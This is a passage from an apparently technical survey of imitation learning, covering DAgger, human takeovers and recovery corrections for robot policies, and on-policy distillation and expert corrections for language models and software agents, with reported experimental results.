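Like extra demonstrations, DAgger cannot correct the expert's faults. If the hurried teleoperator labels the new situations, the actions they choose will again put each mug on the edge of the shelf. Li and Zhang acknowledge this limit in their own work, and Gao and colleagues conclude that adding corrections to the data helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

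Random errors in the expert's labels do less harm than consistent ones. If labels for a gripper position are each off by a centimetre in a random direction, the average of 100 labels is typically off by about a millimetre, but if every label is a centimetre too far to the right, the average is still a centimetre off after a million. In Laskey and colleagues' grid worlds, replacing 30% of the labels with random actions slowed learning for both DAgger and cloning, but both eventually matched the expert.

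A person's labels can also differ from what the same person would do at the controls. Laskey and colleagues had ten students teach a robot to push one object away from a cluster. Each student trained one policy with 60 demonstrations, and another with 20 demonstrations and 40 of the robot's own attempts, which the student labelled afterwards from a slowed-down video. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded in about 60% of trials, compared with about 40% for the others.

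Five of the students then used the labelling tool on runs they had steered themselves. Their labels correlated with their actual commands at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. A likely reason, given in *HG-DAgger* (2018), is that people steer by watching the effects of their actions, and a label has no visible effect. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) tries to improve on DAgger by inferring each person's style. Labelling may not explain the whole difference, because the robot's own attempts also required more complicated corrections, which are harder to learn.

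### When the policy cannot follow the answers

More rounds of DAgger reduce the regret $\gamma_N$ but not $\varepsilon_N$, the error of the best available policy on the collected data. If that policy is wrong in 1% of situations, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\mu = 1$, the guaranteed bound on excess cost never falls below 10. Since $\varepsilon_N$ depends on which situations the policies visited, DAgger can even produce a worse policy than cloning.

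Laskey and colleagues prove this with a task of three left-or-right choices and a learner that must either always go left or always go right. The expert starts left. A quarter of the time, the robot slips to the right instead, and the expert then goes right twice. Otherwise, the expert goes left twice more. Always going left is the better policy because it disagrees with the expert an average of 0.5 times per run, compared with once for always going right. With enough demonstrations, cloning finds this policy because most recorded actions are "left".

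Suppose DAgger starts from a single demonstration in which the robot slips. The recorded actions are left, right, right, so the learner adopts a policy of always going right. Every later attempt then enters the right-hand branch, where the expert's labels are again left, right, right, so the policy never changes. The chance of this is 25% with one initial demonstration and about 6% with two. The policy has no regret because it is the best one for the situations it visits, even though it should avoid those situations. A more flexible policy class would remove the problem in this example.

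### Experts who know more than the learner

An expert can also give correct answers that the learner has no way of working out. Suppose a mug is in one of two closed cupboards, and the expert, who knows which, always opens the right one. The robot has to guess. A cloned policy that guesses wrong faces an open, empty cupboard, which no demonstration contains. With DAgger, the expert labels that situation, and the robot learns to try the other door. But if a sensor could show where the mug is, the robot will not learn to use it first, because the expert already knows and never needs to look.

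*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared experts with different amounts of information and found that DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information. With the other experts, DAgger was only marginally better than training without querying the expert.

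## How well do human corrections work on real robots?

DAgger needs a label in every situation, which is easier for a planning program to provide than for a person, who would have to give the right gripper movement for each of the 200 images in a single attempt to shelve a mug. People also often give labels that differ from how they would steer. *HG-DAgger* describes a safety problem as well, since the half-trained policy stays at least partly in control while the expert labels, which is dangerous in a car.

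In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until the person judges that it is in trouble. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the policy. Only the actions recorded during the takeover join the dataset. The method also computes a risk score from the policy's uncertainty and learns a threshold for that score, and these are used to predict where the trained policy will do badly. HG-DAgger did better than both behavioral cloning and DAgger in simulated and real driving.

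Someone still has to watch the robot all the time, so *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) has the robot request help when it needs it. Its rule combines two tests, novelty (the situation is unlike the training data) and risk (the policy is likely to fail from here), and limits how much help the robot can request. The novelty test would flag a mug in an unusual colour, which may be harmless, but could miss a grasp that is about to slip, because that can look familiar. The driving policy that never brakes because its dashboard light is off would also receive familiar images, so only the risk test could catch the problem.

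### Going back before correcting

People who take over from a robot tend to continue the task from wherever it stopped. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *correction*, which completes the current step, from a *recovery*, which returns the robot to an earlier, familiar situation. In a 1% sample of the DROID robot dataset, they found a correction in 16.6% of episodes but a recovery in only 3.7%. In a simulated assembly task, operators who could intervene as they liked recorded three frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and ten in later rounds.

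RaC requires operators to return the robot to a familiar situation before completing the step. The episode ends as soon as the step is complete, because later steps would otherwise start from situations that the person and the policy created together. To guide the return, the screen shows a heat map of where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations.

The method relies on going back being easier than going forward. A shirt can lie on a table in many acceptable ways, but the hanger has to enter the collar precisely. Suppose an attempt at the step succeeds with probability $p$, and after a failure the robot gets back to a workable start with probability $r$. If it can retry without limit and the attempts are independent, it eventually succeeds with probability

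$$p + (1-p)r\,p + (1-p)^2r^2\,p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)r}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $r = 0.9$, this is 94%, even though the robot is no better at the step itself. A robot that misses in the same way every time would gain nothing from retrying.

Hu and colleagues tested RaC on three real-world tasks using two robot arms: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box. Each test had 60 trials. The robot hung the shirt in 78.3% of trials after five hours of data collection. One earlier system reached 75% with about 89 hours of demonstrations, and another reached about 64% with 116 hours. Those systems were tested in different laboratories with different robots and shirts, so the tenfold reduction in data that the comparison suggests is uncertain. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that RaC needed at most half as much data as collecting more full demonstrations, and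 it consistently beat HG-DAgger.

Policies from later rounds made more recoveries, and their success rate rose nearly linearly with the number of recoveries. Those policies also had more data of every kind, so the relationship doesn't prove that the recoveries caused the success. RaC's advantage over HG-DAgger doesn't prove this either, because the two methods differ in both rules. In the simulated task, ending the episode after the intervention improved results even when operators did not have to recover first, so part of the advantage may come from that rule alone.

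### A separate policy for recovery

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) trains one policy to do the task and another to repair the scene. A coding agent first builds a simulated copy of the workstation and uses it to provoke failures and develop repairs. On the real robot, a vision-language model monitors the task policy. If a ring gets caught on the tip of a peg, for example, the model instructs the recovery policy to push the ring down, checks the result, and restarts the task. If no known repair works, a person steps in, and the recording of their intervention is then used to train whichever policy needed it.

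The team tested four tasks with 20 trials for each version of the system. The figures are numbers of successes.

| Version | Pencil box | Stacking rings | Drawing a tile | Discarding a tile | All 80 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 19 (23.8%) |
| After DAgger fine-tuning | 14 | 15 | 17 | 16 | 62 (77.5%) |
| With recovery skills as well | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 | 70 (87.5%) |

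The first gain is far too large to be chance, but some of it probably came from having any real data, since the starting policy learned from the simulated copy. The test didn't include a comparison with the same amount of ordinary demonstrations. The second gain is eight trials in 80, which could still be luck even though every task improved.

Takeovers also became rarer. In the task of drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to estimate the fourth-round rate precisely, since even a true rate of 35% would produce no takeovers in seven episodes about 5% of the time. In a later 14-minute session on four workstations, people still controlled the robots for 11% of the time.

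### Which parts of a corrected episode to copy

A corrected episode contains the robot's actions, including its mistake, followed by the person's correction. The cloning loss raises the probability of every action in the data, so training on the whole episode also trains the robot to repeat the mistake.

Suppose the arm closes its gripper in the wrong place in 10% of attempts. The developers have 200 good demonstrations and add 50 episodes in which the arm missed and an operator corrected it. Of the 250 recorded approaches, 50, or 20%, now end in a miss. A policy that reproduces these frequencies will have learned to correct a miss, but it will miss twice as often as before.

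Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest a second mechanism in *RePO-VLA*. In such recordings the repair always follows the mistake, so a policy may learn to treat the mistake as the cue for the repair. Their own policy sees only the current observation, not what came before, so simple copying seems the more likely explanation in their case.

They compared several ways of using this material in a towel-folding task. In the disturbed trials, someone interfered with the robot once, for instance by making its grip slip. Each percentage comes from about ten trials.

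| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Plus whole recovery episodes | 0% | not tested |
| Plus only the corrective part of each episode | 40% | 20% |
| Four times the recovery data, with failures, unlabelled | 20% | 20% |
| The same data with a value for each step | 70% | 70% |

Adding whole episodes badly hurt performance. Cutting out the mistakes prevented the damage but did not improve on ordinary demonstrations in this task. But across all four real tasks, adding only the corrective parts raised average success from 25% to 42.5% without disturbance and from 20% to 37.5% with it.

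The last row keeps the mistakes but marks them. Successful and corrective steps get the value 1, and the steps that led to the mistake get 0. In an attempt that simply failed, the label at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$v_t = V\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^3$$

where $V$ is an estimate of how closely the attempt resembled successful ones. Halfway through, the label is an eighth of $V$, so training still treats the early approach as partly useful and the end as nearly worthless. The policy receives the value as an extra input, and in use the developers always set it to 1. Setting it to 1 instead of 0 raised success at towel folding from 14 to 22 trials in 30. The labels need plenty of data, however. With the original amount of recovery data, this version did slightly worse on average over the four tasks than training on the corrective parts alone.

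Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-UMI*, got the opposite result for whole episodes. Their robot learned to fold a cardboard box and hang up a jacket from people who did the tasks wearing grippers like the robot's own. The first policy got 6.8% of the way through the tasks on average. The team then collected two rounds of corrections, each with 60 successful episodes per task. Training on whole episodes raised average progress to 50.7% after one round and 79.8% after two. Training only on the parts where the operator was in control raised it to 47.3% and 69.8%.

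The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. In *RePO-VLA*, people deliberately put the robot into a bad situation and then steered it out, so the first part of each recording was mostly failure. In *Pixel-UMI*, operators made small changes to a motion that was already roughly right, so much of what the robot did by itself was worth copying. Those autonomous segments also supplied information that the original demonstrations lacked, because the wearable grippers had recorded movements without forces or motor commands. With 20 trials per test, a ten-point difference in progress is also fairly weak evidence.

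One compromise is to keep the robot's good stretches and drop the seconds before each takeover. RaC and Recova filter more coarsely. They keep episodes that the robot completed alone, but when a person had to step in, they keep only the human part.

### The bias in takeovers

A takeover dataset is a selective record. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the operator steps in when the policy reaches situation $s$. The situations in which takeovers begin then occur in proportion to

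$$\hat{d}(s)\,q(s)$$

where $\hat{d}(s)$ is how often the policy reaches $s$. DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert labels all of them, so that $q(s) = 1$ everywhere. If operators step in at one slipping grasp in five, such grasps are under-represented fivefold compared with a failure that operators always catch.

In principle, one could correct for this by weighting each recorded takeover by $1/q(s)$, so that each slipping grasp counts five times. That requires an estimate of $q$, and weighting can't help in situations where operators never step in. The formula also applies only to the first moment of a takeover. After that, the operator's actions determine which situations the robot encounters, so the rest of the recording has the same kind of bias as an ordinary demonstration.

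Operators also step in late, because they have to notice the problem first. If that takes a second, an arm that acts ten times a second has already taken ten more actions, and the original mistake may be among them. A policy trained only on data recorded after the operator steps in learns to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them, so it may keep making and repairing the same one.

Going back to an earlier situation, as in RaC, reduces this problem because the person shows the right action near the point where the robot went wrong. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026) does this more precisely with a procedure called Rollback. The operator pauses the robot near a failure and picks an earlier moment from the recording. The robot retraces its movements to that point, and the operator takes over from there. This produces two continuations from the same starting point, the policy's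 and the person's. Rollback works only if the scene can also return to its earlier state, which is impossible if the arm has broken a mug, for example.

The moment when a person takes over from the robot provides useful information, and *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) describes two older methods that use it. IWR gives the corrective segments more weight in training. Expert Intervention Learning also treats what the robot did just before the takeover as evidence of bad behaviour.

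Giving corrections extra weight makes a large difference when they are scarce. If the demonstrations contain 100,000 steps and the takeovers 5,000, the takeovers contribute under 5% of the terms in the loss, and this share shrinks as the policy improves and people step in less. Giving takeovers 20 times the weight would make the two sources count equally in the loss, but it would also train the policy as though people had to take over for half of its steps. The Meituan team gives every retained sample equal weight in its version of HG-DAgger, and *Pixel-UMI* also samples uniformly, so neither result shows whether another weighting would do better.

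Treating a lack of correction as approval introduces its own bias. Adding the robot's unaided successes to the training data relies on the operator to step in whenever something is wrong. An operator who doesn't mind mugs jutting over the edge of the shelf will let the robot leave them there, and the next policy will learn from those recordings too.

When the model triggers the request for help, as in Recova, the operator's timing no longer affects which situations are corrected. The sample is still selective, because it depends on which failures the model can detect.

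### Corrections in words

A person watching a robot can often explain in a sentence what went wrong. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested how much one sentence can fix without retraining the policy. They first sorted the failures of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and $\pi_{0.5}$, on 90 simulated tasks that the policies had not been fine-tuned on.

| Kind of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
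|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands the task, such as which bowl is "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Picks the wrong object | 25% | 22% |
| Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little or too weakly | 23% | 22% |
| Completes the first step and abandons the next | 5% | 7% |

Their method can address only the third kind. A language model translates a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a direction, a size and a time window, and the robot adds the resulting motion to the policy's own actions. The added motion grows from zero and shrinks back to zero within the window. Suppose the largest possible step is one centimetre, the arm acts ten times a second, and "more" sets the peak at 60% of that step. The correction then lowers the gripper by about three centimetres in total. This can deepen a shallow grasp, but it can't make the policy choose the other bowl.

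After researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, a one-sentence correction raised its pick-and-place successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 with a new one. Each failing run of ten trials needed its own sentence. Almost all the successes before correction came from runs where the object happened to be in a familiar position. The arm succeeded in 0 of 30 trials at both folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction.

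A written correction can also do harm if the robot doesn't fail in the same way every time. In one simulated task, putting a mug in a microwave, a correction fixed 5 of 9 failed attempts but caused 8 of 41 otherwise successful attempts to fail. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the results don't show how well ordinary users' corrections would work. A vision-language model was shown the same failures and wrote its own corrections, but these fixed none of them, apparently because the model misjudged the size and timing of the errors.

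Nothing in this method changes the policy, so a new disturbance needs a new sentence. Bahety and colleagues try to make corrections last longer by combining a takeover with a spoken or written reason. If the robot knocks a mug against a coffee machine, the operator takes over and explains that the mug must stay clear of the machine. A vision-language model turns the explanation and the recording into a small program that computes a cost:

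$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\,C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, for example when the mug is near the machine, and 0 otherwise. The correction term rises as the mug gets too close. The task term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the robot from abandoning the task to avoid the machine. When the cost is high enough, the unchanged VLA proposes several movements and the robot carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost.

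The threshold that triggers an intervention is the lowest score in the moments before any recorded takeover, so one cautious operator who takes over early can make the robot intervene in its own behaviour too often.

In a simulated coffee-mug task, this method reached 84% success with eight corrections. HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many corrections, and with three times as many according to one of the paper's two accounts. On a real robot, with three to six corrections per task, average progress was 61.0%, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. HG-DAgger usually needs far more data than this, so the comparison favours the method designed for few corrections. In simulation, the robot could also use the simulator to predict the results of its movements. A rule about distances between objects also can't express how hard to press a plug into a socket.

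### Corrections and reward

A person who corrects a robot has to show it what to do. A reward needs only a judgement of how the attempt went, so in principle a robot can use it to learn from failures that nobody repaired, or to outdo the operator. RECAP, a method that two of these teams used for comparison, combines reward with corrections. It first trains a model $V(o)$ to predict the future reward from an observation. In the Meituan team's version, each step costs 1 (before rescaling) and a failure brings a large penalty. The *advantage* of a run of $N$ actions is then

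$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step. Suppose the model expects the robot to need 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects only 30 more. The advantage is $-50 - 30 + 100 = 20$, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the prediction. RECAP marks the actions with the highest advantage as good, along with all human corrections, and in use asks the policy for good actions.

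The Meituan team compared RECAP with *CFG-DAgger*, which needs no reward model because Rollback already supplies a good and a bad continuation from each starting point. The policy learns to produce either kind on request, and during use the system steers its actions towards the good kind and away from the bad. After 200 demonstrations and 450 Rollback episodes of plugging in an Ethernet cable, CFG-DAgger succeeded in 21 of 30 trials (70%) and RECAP in 18 (60%). The gap in average progress was larger, at 0.90 against 0.67. CFG-DAgger also beat HG-DAgger after every round of collection, which suggests that bad continuations are useful for training when they are labelled as bad. For RECAP, the team left failed attempts out of the policy's training data because including them made the policy worse.

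Liufu and colleagues found no clear winner either. On pouring water and folding a towel, with equal amounts of recovery data, RePO-VLA averaged 70% in undisturbed trials and 65% in disturbed ones, while their reproduction of RECAP averaged 75% and 60%. In both studies, RECAP learned only from recordings that the team had already collected. Neither comparison included a robot that keeps practising with a reward, which could find repairs that no operator had shown it.

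## Do errors compound in language models, and does training on their own outputs help?

Correcting a robot takes a person's time, but another model can correct a language model. That second model can assess every word of every answer, though its assessments may be wrong for text it would never have written.

### Generating text as imitation

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the action only adds that token to the text. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is therefore behaviour cloning, with the same loss. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this difference *exposure bias*.

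*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) applies the standard imitation learning bounds to text generation. The total error over $T$ tokens lies between $\varepsilon T$ and $\varepsilon T^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error per token on reference text. A wrong sign early in a calculation brings the total close to the upper bound, because every later line uses it. An awkward word, or a mistake that the model corrects a sentence later, does not.

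Arora and colleagues measured the growth by having GPT-2, a small early language model, continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. A version fine-tuned on Wikipedia served as the expert. The percentage excess over $\varepsilon T$ grew almost linearly with length, so the total had a quadratic component, as the theory predicts. But the excess was only about 61% when the model always chose the most likely token and 39% when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, whereas the upper limit on the total is about 500 times $\varepsilon T$. The expert was also scoring text unlike its training data, so part of the measured error may be the expert's.

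*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that searches for the passages needed to answer a question, one at a time, and adds each passage it finds to its next query. The model writes no text, but its input also contains its own earlier choices. The researchers knew which passages each question needed, so they could tell exactly which choices were wrong. They first trained the model only on correct histories. On questions that needed four passages, 70% of its queries at the third step and 89% at the fourth already contained a wrong passage. Across all questions, it found another needed passage in 67% of cases when its history contained no wrong passages and in 28% when it did.

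Part of that gap arises because harder questions produce more mistakes. Deleting the wrong passages from a set of contaminated queries raised success from 20.8% to 32.1%, so the mistakes themselves also lowered success.

Qiu and colleagues then replaced half the training examples with situations that the model had reached itself, as in DAgger, and used the list of needed passages to label each one correctly. The model recovered from its mistakes far more often. Inserting wrong passages into correct histories gave only about half of the overall improvement, and using situations collected once at the start gave little more than that. The rest came from collecting new situations as the model changed.

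### On-policy distillation

Most writing tasks have no such list of right answers, so developers use a stronger model as the expert. *Distillation* trains a *student* model to imitate a *teacher* model. If the student learns only from text that the teacher wrote, it has exposure bias. *On-policy distillation* repeats these steps instead:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
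3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

The usual objective is to minimise

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{\pi}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi^E(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the student's text before position $t$, $\hat{\pi}$ is the student and $\pi^E$ is the teacher. This is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over what the student would write. The forward version averages over what the teacher would write.

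The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the student is too small to copy everything the teacher does. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by either of two methods, equally often, and the student always uses the same one. The student's forward KL is infinite, because it gives the other method probability zero, but its reverse KL is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Reverse KL therefore lets a small student specialise, which is why *MiniLLM* (2023) uses it.

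To save memory, many developers score only the token that the student actually wrote:

$$A_t = \ln \pi^E(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \ln \hat{\pi}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student gave the token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is $-2.3$, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the score is $+0.4$.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, took the idea directly from DAgger. They trained students of 77 to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about three billion. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods in summarising, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The method has since become common. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*,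 list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it.

This resembles DAgger, but the labels are much easier to get than a person's, because the teacher can score a whole answer in one pass. The labels are also more detailed than a reward for the final answer. As Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out, a student told only that its answer was wrong doesn't learn where it made the mistake. Unlike DAgger, the usual version trains on fresh answers instead of keeping all the earlier ones.

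### When a stronger teacher does not help

A student model can learn more from a lower-scoring teacher than from a higher-scoring one. Li and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between its score and the teacher's when the teacher was a model of the same size that had been through further reinforcement learning. It did not improve with a seven-billion-parameter teacher, although that teacher scored slightly higher.

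Li and colleagues then used the reinforcement-trained model as the student. With the seven-billion-parameter teacher, it lost its earlier gains, although this teacher scored higher. It ended at about the same level as when its own earlier version taught it. They conclude that the larger model had learned from the same kind of data as the small one and had little new to teach. The experiment also shows that the student copies the teacher's token-by-token habits, which may not be what makes the teacher score well.

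When the student and teacher reason in different styles, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation helps. In one test, fine-tuning on 200,000 answers first gave much better results than on-policy distillation alone, although the student also received more training data. WARM-STAGGER likewise uses demonstrations before querying the expert.

### The teacher on the student's mistakes

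DAgger's guarantee assumes that the expert can choose the right action in any state the learner reaches. A teacher model may not score a student's mistaken reasoning reliably, because such reasoning is unlike the text the teacher was trained on. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, use the term *dual exposure bias* for the combination of this problem and the student's difficulty in continuing its own text after training on the teacher's.

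In tests with two large teachers and a four-billion-parameter student, the teachers' predictions on the student's text differed more and more from their predictions on their own text as the text got longer. The teachers also gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. This second result is weak evidence because even a perfect teacher would show it. The average difference in log-probability is a KL divergence, which is never negative.

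A more direct test is to let the teacher finish the student's answers. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cut 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers to mathematics problems at eight points each, and had the teacher write 16 continuations from each point. On correct answers, the teacher reached the right result at least 93% of the time from every point. On incorrect answers to problems it could usually solve, its success rate fell from 82% at the start to 29% near the end. By then, half of its failures gave the same wrong answer as the student.

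This makes the recoverability $\mu$ large. If a correct answer is worth one point, a wrong line of reasoning can lower the expected score by about half a point even when the teacher takes over. It also makes many labels misleading. Incorrect answers supplied 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those came at points from which the teacher succeeded less than a fifth of the time. About a third of all labels therefore came at points where the teacher would probably have failed.

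Training can look successful in this situation. According to *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026), a teacher given a failed attempt splits its probability between continuing the error and correcting it. If the student is stuck repeating itself, the teacher may predict the repetition too, and the student then gets no signal to change. The KL divergence can therefore fall while the student keeps making the same mistake.

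Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, looked for the consequences by training mostly on failures. They selected 904 problems that their student model solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy on competition problems fell in all eight configurations they counted, even as the KL divergence kept falling. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall in each configuration, independently of the others, eight falls out of eight would give $p = 0.0078$. The evidence is weaker than that because the configurations shared models and test problems. The main test also had only 30 problems, and accuracy changed by 0, $-6.7$ and $-20$ points in three repeats of one configuration.

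The same procedure raised a smaller student's accuracy on school mathematics from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a software fault is unlikely. But the student and the difficulty both differed in this comparison, so it doesn't prove that concentrating on failures caused the decline.

### Early and late tokens

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's labels are much more useful near the start of an answer than near the end. Training on only the first 30% of each answer matched or beat training on all of it, while training on only the last 30% taught the student very little. When the teacher had to continue the student's partial answers, its chance of finishing correctly fell towards the student's as those partial answers got longer.

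Li and colleagues found the same decline in answers longer than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points above the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 2 points above after 16,000. Training worked best with maximum answer lengths of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more. At 15,000 tokens, the instability began at the ends of answers and spread towards the beginning.

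Length alone can't be the cause, since the teacher stayed reliable throughout correct answers. Early labels may also be more useful regardless of the teacher's reliability, because changing an early token changes everything that follows.

The position-bias study weights each token by

$$w_t = 1-\frac{\sum_{k<t}|A_k|}{\sum_{k<T}|A_k|}$$

The weight starts at 1 and falls to 0 as disagreements between student and teacher accumulate. After ten training steps, this weighting raised a student's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 42.4% to 49.3%. The advantage had shrunk to 1.7 points by the end of training, so the weighting mainly made training faster. It also discounts the end of a correct answer, where the teacher's advice is still good. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) instead uses the student's full answer if it is correct and only an early part if it is wrong.

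### Changing the text or the advice

Other methods let the teacher take over before the student's reasoning goes too far wrong. Wang and colleagues measure the probability the teacher assigns to each step of the student's reasoning. When it falls below a threshold, they go back to where it dropped most and let the teacher continue from there. The threshold is lower when the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may then be reasonable. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it. This raised average performance by about 3%.

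In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and student can alternate many times within an answer. The teacher takes over when the student proposes a token that is not among the teacher's most likely choices, and hands back control after writing one that is among the student's. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy was 3.28 points higher than with ordinary on-policy distillation. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the student in control but changes the loss where the teacher gives the student's token a very low probability. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it 0.5, the score is $-13$, and a few such scores can dominate an update. The method gained 3.34 points in mathematics and 4.00 in programming.

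These repairs either discard some of the student's situations or replace them with the teacher's. In the critique-guided study, the student still writes the text. The method relies on the finding that a teacher that follows a mistake when continuing the text can still identify it when asked. Between 73% and 81% of the errors the teacher listed were genuine, regardless of how often it could finish the answer correctly. The test did not measure how many errors the teacher missed.

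The resulting method, CriticOPD, gives the teacher the student's wrong answer and the correct result, and asks it to list the errors. The student reads this critique and rewrites its answer from the last error onwards. The teacher then scores the rewrite using the critique, while the student learns to produce the rewrite without the critique. When the teacher took over three-quarters of the way through the remaining text, it had a 67% chance of finishing correctly on rewrites and a 14% chance on the originals.

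With CriticOPD, a student of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 54.7% on six mathematics tests, up from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation, and one of 0.6 billion averaged 38.9%, up from 34.8%. Leaving out the critique lowered the larger student's average by 5.9 points, compared with 0.85 points for leaving out the correct result. CriticOPD also scored 2.1 points higher than a method that cuts off long answers and about 1 point higher than one in which the teacher takes over. It still needs known results, which many writing tasks don't have.

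### Experts that take over from software agents

Language models also work as *agents*, running commands and reading the results over many turns. A mistake then affects both the text and the outside world. For example, an agent that edits the wrong file has to deal with the changed file as well as its own mistaken reasoning.

The Scale AI study *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs. The researchers converted each run's history into a vector at every turn and compared the students' vectors with the expert's. The distance rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and then kept growing, even though the students had learned by copying this expert. The measure can't separate mistakes from harmless differences in approach.

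Their remedy is *on-policy expert corrections*. The student starts a task, and after a random number of turns, up to 30, a stronger model (the expert) takes over and finishes it. The expert receives the student's full history, with nothing to indicate that another model wrote it. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

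*Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* keeps a run only if the repaired program passes its tests, and trains only on the expert's part of the run. DAgger would ask the expert for one action at a time, and a single action can't be checked by running the tests. The paper adds that querying the expert at every turn would mean reprocessing the long history each time.

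A random handover avoids the selection bias of human takeovers. However, the test filter introduces another bias because it removes situations from which even the expert could not recover. The method also lacks DAgger's guarantee because the situations after the handover depend on both models.

The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

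| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting student, no further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same, but also training on the student's part | 31.8% |
| The same, but keeping repetitive runs | 36.4% |

The student solved 20 more problems when corrections replaced about a third of the demonstrations, with almost the same number of runs. Sampling error is about two points on each score, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a seven-billion-parameter student also gained more from corrections than from plain cloning. Training on the student's part of the runs made no difference for the smaller student but removed almost all the benefit for the larger one, much as training on whole recovery episodes harmed the towel-folding robot.

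Some runs that passed the tests still repeated the same action or read files over and over, and students copied this behavior. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed runs with three identical actions or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

### Web agents and the teacher's style

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are usually unavailable for the strongest commercial models. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) train small web agents using only the text from such a teacher. At each step, the agent writes its reasoning, a plan, notes and one browser action. It sees only the latest page but keeps its earlier responses, so a mistake in its notes can mislead it long after the page has left its input.

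Their method, WebKD, starts with plain cloning of successful teacher runs. The student then attempts the tasks, and the teacher finds the first mistake in each failed run and rewrites the student's responses from there on. In one shopping task, the agent had to report the confirmation code for each order, but its notes recorded only its next click. The teacher added the code to the notes. Standard DAgger would have corrected only the click, leaving the code out.

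Each rewritten response answers a page that the student actually reached, but the teacher's wording is unfamiliar to the student. Ishmam and Marino measure this with *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token. In the reasoning parts, the perplexity of the teacher's text could be ten times that of the student's own, which adds about 2.3 to the average loss per token. The action that fixes the mistake accounted for only a few percent of the total loss, so ordinary cloning would mostly teach the student to write like the teacher.

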